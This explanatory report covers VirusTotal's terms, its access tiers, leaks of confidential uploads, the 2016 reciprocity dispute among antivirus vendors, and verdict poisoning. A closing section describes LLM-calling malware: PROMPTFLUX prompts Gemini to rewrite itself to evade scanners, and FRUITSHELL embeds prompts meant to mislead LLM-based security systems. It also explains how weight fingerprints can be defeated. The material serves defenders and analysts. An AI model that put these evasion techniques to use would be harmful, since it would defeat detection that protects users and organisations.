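VirusTotal's current terms are part of Google Cloud's *SecOps Service Specific Terms*, a contract covering several of Google's security products. Uploaders keep ownership of their original material but give Google, and "those that Google works with", a worldwide, free, perpetual and irrevocable licence to store, modify, publish and distribute everything in the file. GISAID's contributors also give an irrevocable licence, but only to GISAID and people who have accepted its agreement.

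The uploader must also confirm that she owns the file or has all the permissions needed to share it. Few people who upload malware can truthfully confirm this, because the attacker wrote it and has not given permission. Malware authors are unlikely to sue, so in practice the clause matters for files such as a stolen contract or a customer list, where it lets Google argue that the uploader is responsible for sharing them.

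Google has tightened VirusTotal's rule on personal data. The *Historic Terms of Service* (2021) allowed uploaders to submit such data with lawful permission, but under the current terms they agree not to submit any. Read literally, this would rule out many phishing emails, which contain the name and address of the employee they targeted. Security teams upload these emails to identify attacks, so Google either tolerates breaches of the rule or means something narrower by it.

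Paying customers may use what they find only to protect their own staff and systems, and may not pass it on. They must delete all of it when their contract ends. Companies that want to build VirusTotal's data into products they sell need a separate subscription, which bars them from training AI models on the data or using it to compete with Google's security products. Google promises not to train generative AI on customers' data without permission, but this promise does not cover uploaded files, because the definition of "Customer Data" excludes them.

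Google may remove files or users "at any time and for any reason without notice". It promises to notify paying customers without undue delay if it suspends them for breaking the access rules. Exclusion matters less to non-paying users than to GISAID's users, since people can upload a file and read its report without an account.

### From Hispasec to Google

The Spanish security company Hispasec Sistemas developed VirusTotal in 2004, and Google bought it in 2012, according to MundoBytes' *Complete guide to analyzing suspicious files with VirusTotal and understanding the results*. VirusTotal's founder, Bernardo Quintero, still writes to users on its behalf.

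Google's parent company, Alphabet, later placed VirusTotal under Chronicle, a separate security business. A leaflet from VirusTotal (2018) describes it as a service of Chronicle's Irish subsidiary. By 2021 VirusTotal was operating under Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing services, although VirusTotal's terms from that January still named the Irish company as owner.

VirusTotal now also supplies data to a larger product, Google Threat Intelligence. According to a Google employee's post, *Introducing the Google Threat Intelligence Browser Extension* (sukeerth, 2025), the product combines VirusTotal's data with Google's own information and the expertise of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google Cloud's terms treat VirusTotal and Google Threat Intelligence as one service.

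The custodian therefore sells a product made partly from files that people gave it for free, and it competes with some of the companies that supply its scanners. It has an obvious reason to keep the most useful features for its own customers, but also a strong reason to keep uploads free and easy, because the paid product would soon be out of date without new files. GISAID's users have more trouble identifying their custodian's incentives.

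### The access tiers

In October 2025 Quintero announced simpler access tiers, which he presented as a response to complaints from users. He promised that VirusTotal would remain open and collaborative alongside Google Threat Intelligence. VirusTotal (2025) gives these prices:

| Tier | Intended for | Main features | Annual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | individual researchers, academics, teachers | scanning files and web addresses, public API | free |
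| Contributor | companies that supply detection engines | feed of "blindspots", discounts | from free, once accepted |
| Lite | small teams, young start-ups, small security providers | downloads, advanced search, YARA hunting, private scanning | from $5,000 |
| Duet | large organisations | all features, many API requests | depends on size and contribution |

VirusTotal does not define "blindspots" in the announcement. They are presumably files that a company's own engine missed and other engines caught, which would be the samples the company most needs.

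Unlike GISAID, VirusTotal uses "contributor" to mean a company that supplies a scanning engine. Its Contributor tier rewards these companies, while people who supply files get no tier of their own. A hospital that uploads ten thousand samples a year can use only the Community tier for free, and would have to pay at least $5,000 to download someone else's sample. The table omits security vendors that don't contribute an engine, in line with a policy VirusTotal adopted in 2016.

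Lite is described as "non-commercial", although VirusTotal offers it to start-ups and to small companies that sell security services. The term probably means that these customers may not resell the data.

### Why people upload without credit

The technician gets no acknowledgement in a paper, no offer to collaborate and no money, but within minutes she gets results from dozens of scanners, while her company's computers probably run only one. These results are useful to her even if nobody else ever looks at the file, so a custodian doesn't need to persuade her to act for the common good. Uploading also seems to have almost no drawbacks until she thinks about what is in the file.

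VirusTotal collects files as a by-product of doing expensive analysis for the people who upload them. This method would not work for virus sequences, because a laboratory has already done the expensive work of producing a sequence before it can upload one, and it can often identify the virus itself.

VirusTotal's collection depends on which files people are unsure about. If the company's antivirus program had blocked invoice_march.exe, the technician might never have uploaded it. People also upload many harmless files. Some want to check that an attachment is safe, and VirusTotal promotes the service as a way to find false positives (harmless files that a scanner wrongly flags). So a file's presence in the collection is not evidence that it is malware.

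The uploader also has little reason to provide good metadata, because she can get the scan results without explaining where she found the file or what it did to her computer. VirusTotal automatically records the file name, the time and the country. Analysts can see from this that similar files have appeared in six countries in one week, but they usually can't tell whether the files came from victims, from researchers passing the same sample around, or from the attacker.

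Some collection is automatic. Companies write programs that submit every attachment their staff receive. Google Cloud's terms also provide for a browser extension that collects the domain names a person's browser looks up and the IP addresses they resolve to, and shares these with other users. People who already had the extension must opt in, but new users are included unless they opt out. Google says it never ties the data to a user.

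### Confidential files in the collection

Automatic uploads cause the most obvious harm. If a company's mail system sends every attachment to VirusTotal, it uploads contracts, medical letters and salary lists along with the malware. The scanners find nothing wrong, nobody at the company looks at the report, and VirusTotal's paying customers can download the documents.

A researcher called Neis showed how easy it is to find sensitive information. According to *Malware Scanning Services Containers for Sensitive Business Information*, a press report on his talk at a Kaspersky security conference, his YARA rules returned thousands of emails marked confidential, business plans and government emails. He also found 800 restricted FBI alerts, and private keys and login details that could give access to other people's systems.

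The thousands of emails are weaker evidence than they seem, since many companies add a confidentiality notice to every message they send. The FBI alerts are stronger evidence because their senders had marked them amber or red under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that limit how widely a recipient may share a document. ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* explains that anyone who uploads a document labelled green, amber or red breaks the sender's conditions, and that the sender may stop sending them warnings.

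In July 2019 the Israeli firm Otorio, which protects industrial control systems, told VirusTotal that it had found sensitive industrial files in the collection. The files included blueprints with companies' trade secrets, according to CDRinfo's *Malware Samples Logged by VirusTotal Virus Scanner Could Be Used Cyber Attacks*. Otorio blamed security teams that uploaded files indiscriminately without understanding the terms. It said VirusTotal agreed that users needed to know more about how the service works and how to configure their security software.

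In January 2021, Keio University (2021) in Japan warned its members that paying VirusTotal customers can download whatever others upload, so a confidential file sent for a check would be available to those customers. ThreatDown reports that in March 2022 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned organisations about fully or partly automated uploads of confidential attachments.

VirusTotal warns users in its terms, in capital letters, to upload only what they wish to share publicly. The warning is clear, but a person who never opens the website will not see it, and the engineer who connected the company's mail system to VirusTotal may have left years ago.

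People who notice a mistake can use a contact form to ask VirusTotal to delete the file. VirusTotal says it will do everything it can to preserve their privacy, but it cannot retrieve copies that customers have already downloaded. Uploaders also cannot easily black out the private parts beforehand. Sophos, a security company, points out that editing a malicious file may stop the malware from working or change its behavior, which would defeat the purpose of collecting it. Sophos also considers it effectively impossible to reliably remove all personal information from a complicated file.

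### The customer list of 2023

On 29 June 2023 one of VirusTotal's own employees made the same mistake by uploading a spreadsheet of paying customers. It listed each company's name, the name of its VirusTotal group and the email addresses of the group's administrators. SecurityWeek puts the number of customers at 5,600. Some entries belonged to the US Justice Department, the FBI, the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Boyd's *Accidental VirusTotal upload is a valuable reminder* adds that the list included about a dozen people at Britain's Ministry of Defence.

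Customers found the file almost at once. Many had Livehunt rules that searched new uploads for their own domain names, because a file that mentions a company may be part of an attack on it. The spreadsheet contained their domains, so the rules triggered alerts. VirusTotal's *Apology and Update on Recent Accidental Data Exposure* (2023) says the company removed the file within an hour of the upload and that only partners and paying customers could have opened it.

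Deleting the list did not stop the information from spreading, since journalists could still describe entries three weeks later. The damage was modest because names and email addresses don't give access to anyone's account, though they do help someone write a convincing fake message to a security official. The episode is more useful as evidence of how quickly the collection's users react. Several organisations found the spreadsheet among all the other uploads within an hour, and a subscriber looking for a rival's secrets could use the same kind of rule.

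### What an upload tells the attacker

An attacker knows the hashes of his own programs and can search VirusTotal for them every day. As long as a program has no report, he has some reason to think nobody has found it. Once a report appears, he knows that someone has found the program and when they first submitted it.

The attacker learns much more if he has made a separate version for each victim. If he broke into twenty shipping companies and left a slightly different file at each, he can tell which company is investigating him by which file's hash turns up on VirusTotal. The technician's file name can give her away too, because uploaded names appear in the public report. From a name such as "server3_breach_copy.exe", he can tell that she has found the program and on which machine.

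The technician has unintentionally warned the attacker by checking the file. He can then delete his tools, change the addresses they report to, or start encrypting the company's files before she has worked out how he got in.

Searching for the hash before uploading reduces this risk because a search does not create a public report. But paying customers might still notice a sudden interest in an obscure file, because VirusTotal says they can see "lookup and submission activity" for files related to the one they are studying.

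A careful victim could wait to upload the program until the attacker is out of the network. Until then, the other nineteen companies' scanners would not recognise it. The victim's interest conflicts most with everyone else's in targeted attacks like this one, because few other people have a copy and the attacker can identify the uploader. Ordinary mass-produced malware reaches thousands of people, any of whom could have uploaded it.

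Attackers also take a risk if they upload a program to see which scanners catch it, because antivirus companies then get the program before it has reached a victim.

### Private scanning

VirusTotal responds to all these problems by selling a separate service, which it markets to customers who cannot share certain files with other users or are uncomfortable doing so (VirusTotal, 2021). A customer uploads the file through a special form, and it stays on VirusTotal's own computers. Nobody outside the customer's organisation can see the file or the report, and VirusTotal deletes both after a set period, usually 24 hours.

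The customer gets sandbox results, matches with YARA rules and a comparison with files in the shared collection, but not the antivirus companies' verdicts. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* doesn't explain why, but the founding bargain may be the reason. Antivirus companies lend their engines in return for samples, and a private scan would give them none.

A paying customer who forgets to use private scanning and uploads a confidential contract through the ordinary form has shared it like anyone else. Private scanning also can't keep a file out of the shared collection if another victim uploads a copy through the ordinary form.

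The shared collection misses files that other defenders would probably most like to have. Organisations that pay for private scanning tend to be ones that attackers target deliberately, and those attackers may use malware that nobody else has seen. A bank can scan such malware privately and learn from similar samples that other victims shared, without adding its own. Nobody outside VirusTotal can count how often this happens.

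If a private scan suggests that a file is malicious, VirusTotal asks the customer to upload it to the shared collection too. By then the customer knows most of what she wanted to know, and the main benefit of uploading it would be getting the antivirus verdicts that the private scan lacks. Restrictions at Pathoplexus expire automatically, but a private file at VirusTotal never becomes public automatically. If the bank wants to help other victims after it has expelled the attacker, it must have kept its own copy of the file, and someone there must remember to upload it.

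## What happened when VirusTotal tied access to contribution?

VirusTotal was founded on an exchange in which antivirus companies supplied scanners and received samples. But for its first twelve years, a security company could pay for a subscription and receive every other company's verdicts through the API without supplying a scanner. Established antivirus companies complained that start-ups were doing this, and VirusTotal changed its rules on 4 May 2016.

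### How a company could use its rivals' verdicts

Verdicts take a lot of work to produce. Trend Micro's chief technology officer, Raimund Genes, wrote that his company received about 700,000 program files a day and needed people as well as machine learning to remove false positives. A VirusTotal subscriber got the results of that work, and of similar work at dozens of other companies.

In *It really comes down to beer (endpoint security redux)* (2016) and an earlier post, Eckelberry describes two ways a company can use other scanners' verdicts. An analyst who sees that two good scanners have flagged a file can add it to her company's blocklist without studying it. The company can also automate the process by having its product look up unknown files on customers' computers through VirusTotal's API and block those that other scanners have flagged. The customer sees only the product's own warning.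 Eckelberry had a stake in the dispute as a board member of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, but he had also run an antivirus laboratory.

In *All in for security*, Genes complains of a third use. Machine-learning scanners must be trained on files already labelled as harmful or harmless, and start-ups could take those labels from VirusTotal.

A start-up had little reason to add its own scanner to VirusTotal, because it could buy other companies' verdicts whether or not it did. Adding one meant adapting it to VirusTotal's system and letting anyone see which files it missed. Some start-ups also advertised that antivirus was dead, which annoyed the companies whose verdicts they were buying.

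### The two rules

The first rule required companies that made scanners to add them to VirusTotal's public interface before receiving antivirus results through the API. The second required scanners new to VirusTotal to have a certification or an independent review from testers who followed the best practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body that antivirus companies, researchers and testers had founded about eight years earlier.

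The first rule required reciprocity only from competitors. A bank that subscribed to VirusTotal could keep using it as before, because the bank did not make a scanner. The rule also required much more of competitors than GISAID's duty of credit requires of scientists, who can meet it with a few lines in a paper.

The rule withheld antivirus verdicts from companies that didn't contribute, but they could still buy files. Press reports often missed this. The Register's *Infosec freeloaders not welcome as malware silo VirusTotal gets tough* said companies that didn't share samples would have to find their malware elsewhere. But VirusTotal's announcement mentioned only antivirus results, and Palo Alto Networks (2016), a large security company without a scanner on the site, said it would still receive all file samples. A company with a good laboratory could therefore keep buying files and analyze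 them itself. The rule mostly hurt companies that couldn't do this, which were the ones the older firms were complaining about.

### Who gained and who objected

Trend Micro, which had pressed for the change, welcomed it. So did Symantec, Bitdefender and other established companies, which already had scanners on VirusTotal and didn't have to do anything new.

Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that the change would affect Cylance, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and some smaller companies (*Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data*, reprinted by Firstpost, 2016). Cylance said it had given up the verdicts two weeks earlier because it did not want to share its technology, and that it had not suffered. CrowdStrike said it was negotiating and still had access. Palo Alto Networks said its customers would not notice any effect because it did not rely on VirusTotal's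 verdicts.

SentinelOne acknowledged that it had lost the feed against its will, but said that VirusTotal was one of seven outside sources it used to recognise known threats and that it had already found a replacement. Its main product monitored how programs behaved as they ran, so it needed a live computer and could not just scan a stored file. The company said it had offered to find a way to connect its system to VirusTotal but heard nothing back until the dispute became public.

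Andreas Marx, who ran the testing company AV-TEST, told Reuters that detection scores would drop at companies that lost access. Other analysts and executives expected some products to block more legitimate software and miss more real threats, at least in the short term. They all made these predictions within days of the announcement, and neither the experts nor the affected companies gave detection rates from before and after the change.

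### The newcomers join

CrowdStrike worked with VirusTotal for three months to add CrowdStrike's scanner to the service. VirusTotal (2016) announced the addition on 25 August and added a scanner from Invincea, another machine-learning company, the next day. Invincea's chief executive, Anup Ghosh, sided with the older companies. In SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars* (2016), he called it "patently unfair" to improve a product with VirusTotal's data while disparaging the companies that supplied it.

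According to VirusTotal (2017), Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne followed in March 2017, and Cylance's scanner was added on 6 July. All four companies that commentators had accused of free-riding had therefore joined within about fourteen months. The cut-off probably harmed them only briefly, if at all, though smaller companies that nobody named may have fared worse.

Palo Alto Networks built a scanner especially for VirusTotal within ten months, which raises some doubt about its earlier denial that it had any use for the verdicts. But it may have wanted publicity or better relations with the rest of the industry.

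The scanners that these companies supplied complied with the rule, but they did not give VirusTotal's users the methods that had made the newcomers interesting. Palo Alto Networks' scanner compared Windows programs with malware signatures the company already had. It was not for sale as a product, and it did not include WildFire, the system the company said it relied on to judge new files. SentinelOne supplied a machine-learning engine that examined files without running them, although it had said its main defence was to watch programs as they ran.

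Reciprocity rules generally have this problem. A custodian can check whether a company has contributed something, but has more trouble telling whether the company held back its best material.

### Fairness and the power of incumbents

The rule gave the older companies a reason to stay on VirusTotal and the newcomers a reason to join. According to SecurityWeek, VirusTotal had worried that the older companies would withdraw their scanners. Each was paying for research that helped competitors take its customers. If enough of them had left, subscribers would have had no verdicts to buy, and the technician with a suspicious attachment would have had a much less useful report.

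The rule worked because the verdicts on VirusTotal were valuable and hard to replace in full. A start-up would add its scanner if the verdicts were worth the work of adapting the scanner and having its mistakes exposed. SentinelOne's quick switch to another supplier suggests that the rule's power was limited. If good verdicts had been easy to buy elsewhere, the start-ups could have ignored VirusTotal, and the rule would only have reduced VirusTotal's income.

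The critics objected first that the rule suited one kind of technology. VirusTotal asked for a scanner, but a company whose product detects malware by watching a whole computer may have useful knowledge to contribute in another form, such as reports of which files it caught. SentinelOne's later entry weakens this objection because the company found a part of its product that it could supply, but that part had to fit the older companies' model.

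They also distrusted the people who set the terms. SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry* pointed out that AMTSO's members were almost all antivirus vendors and testers. Eckelberry, who publicised the change within hours, was on AMTSO's advisory board and Malwarebytes' board. SentinelOne suspected an "orchestrated coup" by the older companies, though it conceded that this might never be known. The review requirement applied only to new scanners, so the incumbents, who welcomed it, did not have to meet it themselves.

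There is less evidence that AMTSO took part in any plot. Its general manager, Dennis Batchelder, told SecurityWeek that the announcement "took us by surprise". AMTSO then drew up recommendations meant to apply equally to old and new companies, including sharing samples in both directions, playing fair in tests and not using VirusTotal's results in advertising. SecurityWeek had predicted in May that the rules would exclude most of the newer companies, but by late summer it thought they might be an attempt to make peace.

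In practice the review requirement was easy to meet. VirusTotal's rule required only a certification or review, not AMTSO membership as Softpedia reported at the time, and the newcomers used several different testers. The older companies had influence because they could threaten to leave, which would have removed most of the verdicts. They seem to have used that influence to make rivals contribute rather than to keep them out. However, the rules did not guarantee this, and VirusTotal gave rejected companies no outside body to appeal to.

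### Copied verdicts

Those arguing over free-riding assumed that verdicts were useful, but a verdict is much less useful if the company behind it has only copied another company's.

Suppose two scanners each wrongly flag one harmless file in 100. If they judge files independently, both will wrongly flag about one harmless file in 10,000. If the second scanner copies the first, both will wrongly flag one in 100. The second verdict then adds no information, but VirusTotal's report looks the same either way.

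In 2009, a German computer magazine tested whether antivirus companies copied each other's detections. It made a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to flag it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless files and described it in *On the way to better testing* on Securelist. It added fake detections for ten of the files and uploaded all 20 several times. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten files with fake detections, and up to 14 companies flagged the same file.

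Fourteen was the maximum, and the typical figure may have been much lower. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) noted that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky thought that some scanners had probably reached the wrong verdict on their own, by applying aggressive rules of thumb. But the magazine's result also suggests copying, as does a test by another Russian company, Dr.Web. Its chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had sent slightly altered clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at once, and half of all products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them.

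Kaspersky blamed the copying on cheap product tests. Testers with hundreds of thousands of files cannot examine each one, so they may count a file as malware because several scanners flag it. A company that correctly labels a harmless file as safe then appears to have missed a threat, and it can improve its score by copying its rivals' mistakes.

In a comment on the KrebsOnSecurity article, Kurt Wismer defended copying. He argued that companies working together should divide the labour, and that making every company analyse every file would waste their time. That is reasonable when the companies trust one another and users can see that the work was divided. Otherwise, a user who sees 20 warnings will assume that 20 companies analysed the file.

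VirusTotal told antivirus companies in 2016 not to copy each other's detections without checking them, but it can't see what happens in their laboratories. The reciprocity rule did not solve this, because a company can train a scanner on other companies' verdicts, add it to VirusTotal and qualify for more verdicts. The required review might not expose such a scanner, because it would agree with the others and therefore do well in the kind of test that Kaspersky criticised. AMTSO had long favoured tests that run fewer files, all properly checked, which would make copying less rewarding.

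### Poisoned files

If antivirus companies copy one another's verdicts, an attacker can get a harmless program blocked on millions of computers by causing only a few scanners to flag it. In August 2015 Reuters, citing two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky, reported that the company had done this to its rivals. iTnews reprinted the report as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*.

According to the former employees, Kaspersky's engineers inserted malicious code into a common piece of software and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival scanners correctly flagged the altered file. If it resembled the original closely enough, they also flagged the original and disabled it on customers' computers. The former employees said this went on intermittently for more than ten years, most intensely from 2009 to 2013, with Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They said co-founder Eugene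 Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his software.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said its only such experiment was the public one with 20 harmless files, and that it had itself been attacked in 2012, when someone tricked its scanner into flagging legitimate files. Leading antivirus companies discussed these attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, and Kaspersky says nobody established who was responsible.

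There is good evidence that the attacks happened. Batchelder, then at Microsoft, recalled that in March 2013 the company's antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer code because someone had uploaded a doctored version. His team then found thousands of altered files. AVG's former technology chief described similar waves about four times a year for four years. The evidence against Kaspersky is much weaker. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and an Avast executive suspected malware writers who wanted some fun.

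The 2016 rule would not have stopped the poisoner, who had to upload files but did not need the verdicts. It also would not have excluded Kaspersky, which already supplied a scanner. Companies reduced the problem by filtering out doctored samples and relying less on each other's verdicts. VirusTotal could have required uploaders to identify themselves, but it would then have lost files from people who would check an attachment only if it took a minute.

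### Contribution by quota

Other exchanges measure contributions in samples or information instead of asking for a scanner. The Cyber Threat Alliance, which Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks started in 2014, initially required each member to share 1,000 new malware programs a day. Lennon reports in *Rival Security Firms Launch Malware Sharing Initiative* that members could count only programs that they had found within the previous 48 hours and that were not already on VirusTotal. This stopped members from meeting the quota with material that everyone had.

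In SearchSecurity's *Q&A*, Rick Howard of Palo Alto Networks says he got a daily report on which members had missed their quota, and that members telephoned each other and argued until the problem was fixed. But the quota was too small to matter. Palo Alto Networks alone collected 20 million samples a week and had to contribute only 7,000 of them, about one in 3,000.

By 2017 the Alliance had replaced the quota with a score. Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it’s good to share* (2017) reports that members had to earn 10,000 points a day. They got five points for an item nobody had shared before, such as a malware file or a web address, and ten for each piece of context, such as the likely attacker or the industry under attack. A member would need to share 2,000 new items a day without context, but only 286 with three pieces of context attached to each.

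The score therefore rewards the metadata that VirusTotal's uploaders have little reason to provide. It also gives members a reason to guess at an attacker's identity to earn points. The Alliance's president, Michael Daniel, said the Alliance planned to refine the scoring as it learnt what members found useful. Early on, 40 to 50 percent of the shared data was new to many members, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017), though the company was a founder of the Alliance and had reason to praise the results.

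AMTSO runs a smaller exchange, the Real-Time Threat List. The three arrangements ask for different things:

| Exchange | What a company must give | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, 2016 rule | a scanner in the public interface | other scanners' verdicts |
| Cyber Threat Alliance, 2017 | 10,000 points' worth of information a day | the members' shared database |
| Real-Time Threat List, 2025 | 200 samples a day | full access to the sample feed |

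AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025) reports about 18,500 new samples a week on the list, nearly 30% of which appear there before any other source has them. Thirteen members could supply nearly all of the weekly total by uploading the minimum, so either few companies take part or many upload less than that, unless AMTSO leaves duplicates out of the count.

Daily quotas suit companies that collect malware from millions of customers. A hospital that finds one unusual program in five years could never meet them, and neither could most academic researchers. They can get files from free collections such as MalwareBazaar, but an exchange that excludes them loses whatever they find. For this reason, AMTSO lets independent researchers and national computer emergency teams send samples to its list without joining or meeting the quota. The emergency teams send between 225 and 800 a week.

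## What would an AI agent specimen consist of, and what could it show?

A whole malware specimen often fits in one file, but an AI agent has several parts, which different companies may hold. The scaffold might run on a rented server, while the weights stay with the model's developer and the agent's notes are stored in someone else's online account. A person who finds one part usually cannot get the rest, so a repository of agent artifacts would receive mostly partial specimens. Its users would have to know how much they can conclude from each.

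| Artifact | Who can collect it | What a match suggests | How easily it changes | Harm if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | anyone who holds the file | same file | any edit changes it | very little |
| Weights | the developer; the owner of the computer that ran them | same model | altering them takes computing power | none if already public, otherwise severe |
| Prompt | whoever has the scaffold; the model's provider | same purpose, perhaps same author | anyone can reword it | may help imitators or name victims |
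| Scaffold code | the owner of the computer; its hosting company | same program or a relative | a few minutes' editing | others can reuse it; may contain working passwords |
| Logs | provider, operator and victim, each for its own side | same behaviour | an agent may falsify those it can reach | private data, passwords, attack methods |
| Accounts and addresses | the services that issued them; the victim | same operator, for a while | new ones are cheap | may expose an innocent owner |

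### Weights and hosted models

When an agent calls a hosted model, which runs on its provider's machines, outsiders have no weights to hash. The agent's own computer holds only an API key, a password that identifies the customer to the provider. Only the provider can look up every request made with that key, and so link sessions in Seoul and São Paulo that look unrelated to the people affected. If the operator switches to a competitor's model, even the provider cannot link the agent's earlier sessions to its later ones, because neither company sees the other's records.

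A model's name in a scaffold is weak evidence of which weights the agent used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malicious program that Google found in June 2025. The program requested the "latest" release of a Gemini model, so identical copies run six months apart could have used different weights.

An investigator can collect a model's weights if the agent ran them on a machine the investigator controls, such as a hacked company's server. The danger of releasing them depends on the model. Another copy of a freely downloadable model does no harm, but anyone could run a leaked copy of an unreleased model, and its developer could not get it back. A public model that someone has retrained for hacking falls between these two cases, and the custodian might have to test it to learn how dangerous it is.

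### Prompts, scaffolds and accounts

A prompt can last longer than the code around it, even though it is easy to reword. One version of PROMPTFLUX instructed Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour to evade antivirus scanners. If that had worked, one infected computer would have produced 24 different hashes a day. But each new version was supposed to keep the same API key and rewriting instructions, so an analyst could have found them all by searching for either. Google thinks the program was still in testing. In the first version it describes, the author had disabled the self-rewriting function.

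Scaffolds are harder to interpret because many are public. Two investigators who find the same popular coding tool learn little unless both copies have the same unusual change. Some attackers don't bring a scaffold. QUIETVAULT, a password stealer in Google's report, prompts AI tools the victim has already installed. A collector who wanted the whole agent would then have to take the victim's software and perhaps their account records.

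Accounts cause a similar problem. Google's analysts report that PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine, sent prompts to a model hosted by Hugging Face, probably using stolen API keys. An investigator who traced a stolen key to its registered owner would have found another victim. A repository that published the owner's name next to the malware could seriously harm that person.

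Hashing solves this only when the original value is hard to guess. A long random API key is impossible to guess, so two companies can safely compare hashes of keys to see whether they have met the same one. But internet addresses of the older, still common kind have only about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within an hour. Anyone could then look up a hashed address in the resulting list.

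### Why a small change produces a new hash

The 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash represent 256 bits, each a 0 or a 1. SHA-256 is designed so that changing a single bit of a file changes each bit of the hash as if at random, with a probability of one half. On average, 128 bits change, and about 95% of the time the number is between 112 and 144.

Two unrelated files also have hashes that differ in about 128 bits, so an investigator comparing two different hashes cannot tell whether the files are nearly identical or have nothing in common. The designers intended this, because otherwise a forger could work toward a chosen hash in small steps.

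Weights can acquire new hashes even when no one is trying to disguise them. A developer may save the same numbers in another format, split them among eight files instead of four, or add a note about the licence. A custodian could prevent some of these changes in the hash by telling contributors to hash only the numbers, in a fixed order. The hash would still change if someone had altered the numbers even slightly.

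### Six sightings of one model

Suppose six organisations each find a file of model weights on a hacked server, and all six files descend from one public model with 30 billion parameters. Three are unchanged copies. Two have been compressed with the same program, which rounds each number to fit in 4 bits instead of 16 and shrinks the file from 60 gigabytes to 15. Somebody has retrained the sixth on examples of hacking.

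| Sighting | What happened to the model | Exact hash | Lineage fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | nothing | group A | group 1 |
| 4, 5 | identical compression | group B | group 1 |
| 6 | retraining | group C | group 1 |

The hashes sort the six sightings into three groups, so an analyst who relied on hashes alone might report three unrelated models. A fingerprint, which measures similarity, should put all six sightings in one group. The analyst needs both results because the fingerprint shows that the files have a common ancestor, and the hashes show that sightings 4 and 5 are closer to each other than to the rest.

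Neither result shows how many agents are running. One file can serve a thousand agents at once, or sit unused on a disk. Three of the sightings might also be of a single agent that moved from server to server. To count agents, an investigator needs timestamped logs or records from the companies whose computers the agents are using.

### How a fingerprint works

The simplest fingerprint treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. This measure, the cosine similarity of lists *u* and *v*, is *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Retraining usually changes the weights only a little. If the change has 5% of the magnitude of the original weights and points in an unrelated direction, the similarity is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999. Two models of the same shape that started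 from different random weights would score near 0, even if they gave similar answers.

An attacker who knows about this measure can defeat it. A layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. If the attacker shuffles them and rearranges the connections to match, the model behaves exactly as before, but its list of weights no longer lines up with the original and the measured similarity drops sharply. A more robust fingerprint has to match the two models' units first, or compare something that shuffling doesn't change, such as which texts produce similar outputs from a layer.

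An attacker can go further and train a new model on the old one's answers. The new model may behave like the old one without inheriting any of its weights. A fingerprint based on weights would show no relationship between the two, and whether one exists is debatable. A custodian would have to decide what counts as descent before it could measure any fingerprinting method's error rate.

Without the weights, investigators can only compare behaviour. They can ask two systems the same questions and check whether the answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. The volunteers who studied the agents on Tencent's cloud did something similar when they judged from the agents' writing that the underlying model was probably not Claude. Behavioural evidence is weaker because a prompt can change a model's style and developers often train models on one another's output.

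Errors also multiply as a collection grows. A thousand sightings make 499,500 pairs. If nearly all of them are unrelated and the fingerprint wrongly links one unrelated pair in a thousand, it will produce about 500 false links, each of which could merge two separate families. A laboratory that tried the same fingerprint on 100 unrelated pairs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors. A custodian should therefore test a fingerprint on far more pairs than a small demonstration would use, including some that people have deliberately disguised.

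### AI-related samples in existing collections

Security researchers already search malware collections for some of these artifacts. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, a 2025 talk by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelOne's research team, describes one such search. A program that calls a hosted model usually contains a key and a prompt, so the researchers wrote rules that recognised the format of different providers' keys and applied them to a year of files on VirusTotal. They found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys.

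Those numbers are a poor measure of how much AI malware exists. Most of the samples were harmless programs whose keys had leaked, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. A repository that accepted any file with a key in it would fill up with programs whose keys had been left in by mistake, and anyone who could download the files could use those keys to run up bills on the programmers' accounts.

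Searching for prompts worked better. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro looked for text structured like instructions to a model, then had a small language model judge whether the instructions were malicious. They found several previously unknown programs, including MalTerminal, which they think may be the earliest known malware that calls a language model. The keys still helped stop malware once they had found it, because a provider can cut off a program's access to its model by cancelling the key. Google likewise disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX.

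Google's 2025 report lists five malware families that contain prompts or call models, three of which Google had seen in real operations. Most are far from being self-replicating agents. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, queries a model for one-line Windows commands and runs the output. FRUITSHELL contains prompts meant to get past security systems that use language models. If a custodian used a model to screen new deposits, a sample like FRUITSHELL would expose that model to text written to mislead it.

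These collections also miss much of attackers' AI use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers increasingly used AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware. An attacker who does this on their own computer may leave no key or prompt in anything the victim receives.

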